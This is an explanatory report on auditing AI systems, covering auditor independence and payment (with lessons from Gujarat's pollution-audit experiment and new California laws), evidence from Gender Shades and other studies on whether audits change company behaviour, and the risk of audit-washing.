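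A compulsory audit also answers part of Gyges's objection about authority, since a company cannot cancel a legal duty when it dislikes the findings. It does not settle how much the auditor sees or how much of the evidence the public can read, the main points of dispute in the voluntary arrangements. A yearly audit is also too infrequent to keep up with the models. Anthropic's August report described the models it had in mid-July, and by November METR was assessing how AI had changed the company's research since then. A yearly audit will work best for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, and continuous monitoring will be needed to cover the rest.

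## Who may audit, and who checks the auditors?

Laws in New York City and the EU require audits but let the audited organization choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient. In many places, unqualified firms can also sell AI audits, because almost anyone may call themselves an AI auditor. Other industries have had the same problems for decades, and researchers tested a remedy in one of them.

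### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Auditors measured each plant's emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

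Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the plant readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
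4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Some 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

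Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that several of the researchers belong to, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A likely reason is that the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for going slightly over the limit, but made such threats in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than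 ten times the limit. More honest audits changed the plants' behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have taken the money without doing more work.

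In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. Software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price.

### What carries over to AI

Audits of hiring tools are the closest match to Gujarat's pollution audits. There are many employers, the calculation is short, and a second auditor could repeat it from the same data. New York City could assign auditors from a list, charge employers a fixed fee and recheck one audit in five. Rechecking would probably have caught the impossible impact ratios and random scores in some published audits. But the city's law sets no pass mark, so a more honest audit would not expose employers to the kind of penalty Gujarat's worst polluters feared.

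The method is harder to apply to frontier developers. A pollution reading has a standard unit and a legal limit, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might reward auditors for giving the conventional answer. Rechecking would also expose a company's secrets to more people.

Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them volunteered than the new system needed. Few organisations could audit a frontier developer, and each would need time to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year when audits are complex.

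Political conditions also helped in Gujarat. According to 3ie, which promotes the evaluation of development programmes, industry and auditors broadly agreed that the old system was not working. The regulator took part in the study from the start. An AI company that is content with its current auditor would have less reason to cooperate.

### Choosing, paying and approving auditors

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields, mainly in the United States. They warn that a "third-party" audit may be no better than a self-assessment if the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and has little obligation to act on the findings. The features they compare include four that affect whether anyone should trust the auditor.

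**Who selects the auditor?** Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one, which pushes other inspectors to be lenient too. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were also more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. The evidence is mixed on whether making companies change auditors helps, partly because a new auditor has to learn how the company works.

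The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. An auditor of AI systems that also sells advice on building them could face the same conflict of interest.

In every system Raji and colleagues examined where the auditee chose and paid the auditor, an official body had to accredit the auditor. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect, most of whom were abroad.

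The hiring-software company HireVue made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read its audit, so readers could not freely discuss the audit's weaknesses.

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also suggest an oversight board that could discipline auditors and decide whether they may sell other services to the companies they audit.

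### California's register of auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors. Its lawmakers had tried several times to require AI audits, including in an early version of SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, which standards apply and how to keep auditors independent. On September 9, 2026, the governor signed two laws to address this.

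AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A journalist who tests a chatbot from outside would probably not have to register.

Auditors register by paying a fee and describing their services, qualifications and methods. They do not have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The law requires them to assign people who together have the skills for the audit, and to follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist.

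The rules on independence are more specific:

- Auditors may not have a relationship with the auditee that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee does not count as one.
- They may not audit anything they played a material part in designing, building or operating.
- They may not assign someone who held a job with the auditee in the past 12 months that involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
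- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit.

An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, they can start negotiating for a job as soon as their work ends, so an auditor who hopes to be hired still has a reason to please the company.

Under AB 1405, anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through a state website. The state can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. But the auditor delivers the report to the auditee, and the law requires neither to publish it. Outsiders will therefore seldom have enough information to complain, and a company that received an undeservedly good report has no reason to. The auditor's own staff may be the best source of complaints, and the law protects them from retaliation.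 The law does not provide for random rechecks like those in Gujarat.

Licensed accountants can meet the law's requirements on independence and reporting by following their profession's own rules. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This arrangement avoids duplicating an established system of discipline, but following accountancy rules does not show that an accountant understands machine learning. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, similarly argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

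### California's independent verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), in recognition of their expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria. It must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the companies they assess.

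An IVO may charge those companies a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. That removes one of the pressures Gujarat's auditors faced, but it does not stop a company from choosing a more lenient IVO next time.

This law does not require companies to hire an IVO or have an audit, but doing so may give them a legal advantage. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can consider whether the system had an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, though the audit would not settle the case.

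In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents SB 813 as a response to inaction in Washington. Supporters also say it will help companies find competent assessors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are "required or expected".

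The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the July version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member commission to set standards for AI audits. It argued that "no seven individuals" could be expert in health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Lawmakers removed the commission in August, along with the state's duty to write the standards. The agency will instead convene working groups to help identify standards, and their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise but also gives the companies a say in the standards that auditors may apply to them.

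The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed the August changes but still opposed the bill. It made three main objections:

- Designating IVOs is premature while methods are still developing and the state has not decided which uses of AI need an audit.
- The bill does not require IVOs to have any minimum experience or recognised accreditation.
- Companies may feel obliged to buy "voluntary" audits because courts can take them into account.

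The second objection is the most serious, because a state designation could make a weak auditor look trustworthy. The agency could fix this by setting demanding criteria. The alliance would prefer California to rely on international accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, could help with audits of a company's processes, but it would not show that an auditor can judge whether a model is dangerous.

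The first objection is weaker. If a state doesn't decide who is qualified until it requires audits, companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has checked them. OpenAI, a member of the alliance, called the two California laws a step in the right direction, although it would prefer a national requirement.

### National proposals

Virginia's HB 797 moves more slowly, calling for a study of licensing. The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would go further than either state. As the California committee describes it, a federal centre would license IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those that broke them. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. In July one of the two members, Jay Obernolte, followed the draft with a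 bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The White House has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company will have an "independent external auditor" assess its internal controls, and a committee of its board will then review the auditor's reports.

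Desai points out that the accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one commissioned a thorough investigation and the other a narrow review by a firm that had helped design its controls. Her description of the gap is accurate, though her firm would gain from stricter rules. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time.

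The table compares these arrangements with some that are already in force.

| | Who selects and pays the auditor | Who approves auditors | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Software selects at random, and the plant pays a fixed price | The state regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| New York City's hiring-tool audits | The employer or the tool's vendor | Nobody | The public, in summary |
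| EU platform audits | The platform | Nobody, though the platform must check that the auditor is capable and independent | The public, without confidential material |
| California's covered audits, from 2029 | Usually the auditee | The state registers auditors but does not test them | The auditee, unless another law requires more |
| The "Great American AI Act" draft | The developer | A federal centre | The federal centre, which would publish combined findings |
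| The White House accord | The company | Nobody | A committee of the company's board |

The federal draft would do the most to keep out incompetent auditors. But developers could still choose among the licensed ones, so auditors would have a reason to compete on leniency.

Government assessors would avoid that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. The case is much weaker for hiring tools, where a public body would have to examine far more systems. A government agency also needs enough staff. The institute warns that a deadline for official tests would let developers release models unchecked if the agency could not finish in time.

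### Too few auditors, and who should pay them

Qualified people are scarce. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said there were too few resources for complex audits. These groups had an interest in saying so, but supporters of audits also want to expand the field. Public bodies are short of staff too. A 2022 bill in Congress would have created 75 posts at the Federal Trade Commission to help it oversee automated decisions.

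The shortage makes strict rules on independence harder to apply. Suppose only three organisations can audit a particular developer. If one helped design the developer's safety tests and another sells it consulting services, strict rules would leave only the third. The developer cannot easily replace that auditor, which protects the auditor's independence, but nobody else is available if its work is poor. The Illinois law on frontier developers requires audit reports to disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, but this does not increase the number of auditors.

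Having only a few auditors might also make each one more careful of its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but point out that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have recently failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

More funding could increase the supply of evaluators. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. It also suggested grants for new organisations and a possible licensing system. These proposals would address the conflict of interest better than most current rules do, although Anthropic still chooses its own embedded evaluators.

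Pooled funding can come from the audited companies instead of taxpayers. Gujarat's plants still pay for their audits, but they cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the price. Frontier developers could similarly pay a compulsory fee into a fund that a public body controls. That body could appoint each auditor for several years and pay a second team to recheck part of the work.

A government that controlled the fund could put pressure on auditors itself, for example by dropping one whose findings embarrassed it. Gujarat's software prevents this by choosing auditors at random, but that offers little protection when there are only two or three candidates. Fixed terms would help, because an auditor could then publish an unwelcome finding without immediately losing the work.

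## Do audits change what companies and agencies do?

In the Gujarat experiment, researchers chose at random which factories got better audits, so they could show that those audits reduced pollution. The best-measured case in AI involves products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Audits were not assigned at random, but researchers tested the same products before and after an audit and compared them with two others that the audit had left out.

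### Testing the same products twice

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do well overall while often failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men each made up 21% to 30% of the collection.

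In spring 2017 the three products classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, but their error rates were 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. The pattern was much the same among the South African portraits alone, where picture quality varied less. This suggests that the difference did not arise just because the African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones.

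The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test, adding Amazon and a small company called Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
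| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could move an error rate of 35% by roughly 6 points either way. The improvements were much larger than that. Each product's overall error rate also fell by 6 to 8 points, so the improvements did not come from making the products less accurate for other groups.

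IBM reported an even better result, an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs, but it counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 17%.

### Did naming the companies make the difference?

All three companies audited in *Gender Shades* released updates within about 190 days of receiving the results. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them. Naming competitors together may also have put pressure on each company, because none would want to be the only one that had not improved.

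The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so those products may have improved too. Face analysis was also advancing quickly, and the named companies might have released better versions without the audit. The largest gains were for darker-skinned women, which fits a response to the audit, but a general upgrade could have had the same effect because the programs already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

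The study also cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of private warning. The companies knew the results before the public did, and may have started work because they expected to be named. With only five companies, other differences between them could also have affected the results.

A later test fits the idea that companies respond to being named. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft and Amazon had been publicly audited by then, but Clarifai had not. In classifying gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19 for Clarifai.

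But when the same products guessed people's ages, the gaps were about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. Their results are consistent with that, but they had no earlier figures for age to compare with. Guessing an age to within eight years is also harder than choosing between two genders. The gender test may have been too easy because it used celebrities. All three companies sold programs that recognised famous faces, and might have trained on the same people.

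Companies may also overlook groups that auditors have not considered. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found that Amazon's gender classifier scored 100% on women in the "attractive" group but 89% on those in the "unattractive" group.

### What became of the products

In June 2020, during protests after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition market. Days later Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition product, Rekognition, to the police for a year, saying this might give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Microsoft said it would not sell such software to the police until a federal law governed its use.

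*Gender Shades* contributed to the pressure on these companies. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to the police. The protests also contributed, as did a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots (Fortune, 2020).

Amazon extended its pause on police use of Rekognition in 2021 without giving a reason or an end date, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear how well the company has kept to the pause, which is voluntary and gives outsiders no right to check. In Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, Amazon executives say it has, while a former employee who is suing the company alleges that it sold the service to British police. Biometric Update later reported that the US Justice Department had used Rekognition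 under contracts that got around the pause.

In June 2022, Microsoft closed its features for guessing gender, age and emotion to new customers, citing the risk that customers would use such features to stereotype people or deny them services. Its program had already been almost perfectly accurate on gender in two audits, so Microsoft withdrew the gender feature after largely fixing its measured bias.

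### Which audits have consequences?

Birhane and colleagues looked for consequences across academic audits and six other kinds of audit, and they describe concrete changes as "fairly uncommon". They defined consequences broadly, counting media coverage as well as changes to a system, its operator or the surrounding rules. They describe the results in words and give no overall success rate.

| Who did the audit | Typical consequences | Example |
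|---|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear, with occasional reforms | The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a training dataset, withdrew it |
| Journalists | Regulation, lawsuits and reforms | Officials abolished a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Civil society groups | Court victories, bans and suspensions | The ACLU won an order stopping algorithmic cuts to disability support in Idaho |
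| Government bodies | Fines and new standards | Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Companies, in published reports | Reforms and promises of future changes | Reviews of hate speech and human rights on companies' platforms |
| Law firms | Reversals and forced disclosure when they act for affected people, and unclear results when they act for companies | Foxglove, a non-profit, helped overturn an algorithm that graded British school-leavers |
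| Consultancies | Mostly unclear | A consultancy's work influenced a White House document on AI ethics |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits by journalists have the most impact. They also found that effective auditors tend to name a specific target and say what should change. Besides measuring, these auditors find out who is being harmed, publicise the results and work with people who can bring a lawsuit or organise a campaign. Whether they audit a system before or after its launch seems to matter less.

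These lessons are plausible, but the study cannot show that any of these features caused the consequences. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in the field. Journalists can also drop an investigation that finds little, while academics may publish theirs anyway. It is also often hard to say whose audit deserves the credit. Birhane and colleagues credit journalists with helping bring about a settlement over Facebook's housing ads, but academics had been testing Facebook's ads as well.

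Auditors report that companies resist. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 65% of the auditors who answered said auditees had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. Of all respondents, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. One audit executive said that legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their companies' models discriminate.

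### Recent cases

Audits of government systems have helped some of the people those systems harmed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes audits of an algorithm that the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used in connection with student grants. The audits revealed that the algorithm was discriminatory, and affected students obtained redress. The paper also discusses Twitter's image-cropping program, which users had accused of bias. Twitter published the code, offered prizes to people who could show it caused harm, and stopped using the program for most image previews.

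Other audits from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. X and Pornhub resisted their auditors' findings, and New York City declined to investigate everything that state auditors had found. But METR's criticism led Anthropic to plan a revised risk report, and a court let a lawsuit over Meta's education ads proceed.

The European Commission's fines against X and AliExpress are not clear successes for auditing, because both platforms' auditors had withheld relevant opinions. *Beyond the Checkbox* found that the compulsory audits of large platforms were inconsistent and lacked methods for testing complex algorithms.

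### Why successes are easier to find

An audit that leads to a fine or a withdrawal makes news, while one that a company ignores may leave no public trace. Suppose 20 out of 100 audits lead to a change, and the public hears about 80% of these successes and 20% of the failures. It then hears of 16 successes and 16 failures, so the success rate appears to be 50% instead of 20%.

Nobody knows what share of audits change what companies and agencies do, because no complete register of audits exists and few auditors share their results. The audits missing from the public record probably include many that had no effect.

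The published record also misses some successes, because outsiders seldom hear about faults that a company's own staff find and fix before launch. Academic audits can take years to have an effect, so a review soon after publication will miss some of it. The bias towards published successes is probably stronger for outside audits, whose authors want attention, than for internal ones. To measure the success rate properly, researchers would have to list each audit when it starts and follow every recommendation.

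### Audit-washing

An audit can also do harm if it makes a bad system look trustworthy. In a German Marshall Fund report, Goodman and Trehu call this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company might commission a narrow audit, receive an accurate report on a few harmless matters, and then advertise its product as audited.

HireVue, a hiring-software company, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and decided what the audit would cover. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. The company did stop using facial analysis, but according to Birhane and colleagues it announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

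Goodman and Trehu cite privacy assessments as a precedent. When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor, who checks whether the company meets the goals it set for itself. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

Goodman and Trehu's longest example is less clear-cut. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. The auditors' final report, in 2020, called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. Goodman and Trehu doubt that an audit with such vague results can count as a success. But such a critical report hardly made Facebook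 look good, and one of the auditors later wrote that the audit had produced important, tangible results. The main problem was that no one had the power to enforce the recommendations.

Audit-washing can occur without bad faith. Jin and colleagues argue that a loosely written standard, such as the one for DNA software, can contribute to it. Most of the evidence for audit-washing comes from individual cases like these, which show that it can happen but not how often a favourable audit leads customers or regulators to trust a system they should have rejected.

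### When the goal itself is the problem

In a related criticism, Ragnedda and Ruiu accuse auditors of "bias laundering", meaning that they check how well an institution pursues its goal without questioning the goal.

Raji and colleagues, who include both creators of *Gender Shades*, point out that gender classification software excludes people who are neither male nor female and can reinforce stereotypes even when it is accurate. They objected when several proposed laws treated audits of such software as a way to certify facial recognition as safe. The attempt to fix the bias also caused harm, because IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

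An auditor can test how well a system works without approving of its purpose. Campaigners used the error rates in *Gender Shades* to argue against any police use of facial recognition. The danger is that someone may treat a good result as permission to use the system.

### Making audits harder to misuse

Goodman and Trehu want every audit to state who conducted it, what they examined, why, and by what method and standard. A good scope statement for *Gender Shades* would specify that the test covered official portraits and two gender labels, not whether the software could identify a suspect. That would make it harder to cite a good result in support of police use.

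Audit results should be published. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents wanted the law to require this; 42% favoured publishing the full code, methods and results, and 39% only the main figures. Publishing only the main figures would protect more of a company's secrets, but readers could not check how the auditor had calculated them. IBM's 3.5% figure is an example of why readers need to be able to check.

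Someone should have the power to stop a system. Of the auditors surveyed, 53% lacked the power to require changes before a system went into use. Auditors don't need this power themselves if a court, regulator or elected official has it and is willing to use it. Such authorities ended both Amsterdam's welfare model and the Idaho disability cuts. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that a public body's contracts should let it switch off a supplier's system without losing essential data or services. Otherwise, the body may have the legal power to stop the system but depend on it too much to do so.

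**Affected people should help set the questions.** Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. The EU's AI Act only encourages their participation in assessments of fundamental rights "where appropriate". In the survey, 41% of auditors said involving the people most at risk was critical, but only two auditors supplied documents showing they had done so. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference.

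Participation can also be superficial. One company's head of internal audit described workshops that had led to a few small product changes, but never to a change in a model or its data. Amsterdam's Participation Council had more influence, but it could not stop the project. Giving such a council a veto would raise the question of whom it represents, because welfare recipients may disagree among themselves. A more modest rule would require the agency to answer the council's objections publicly before launch and let the council choose some of the auditor's questions.
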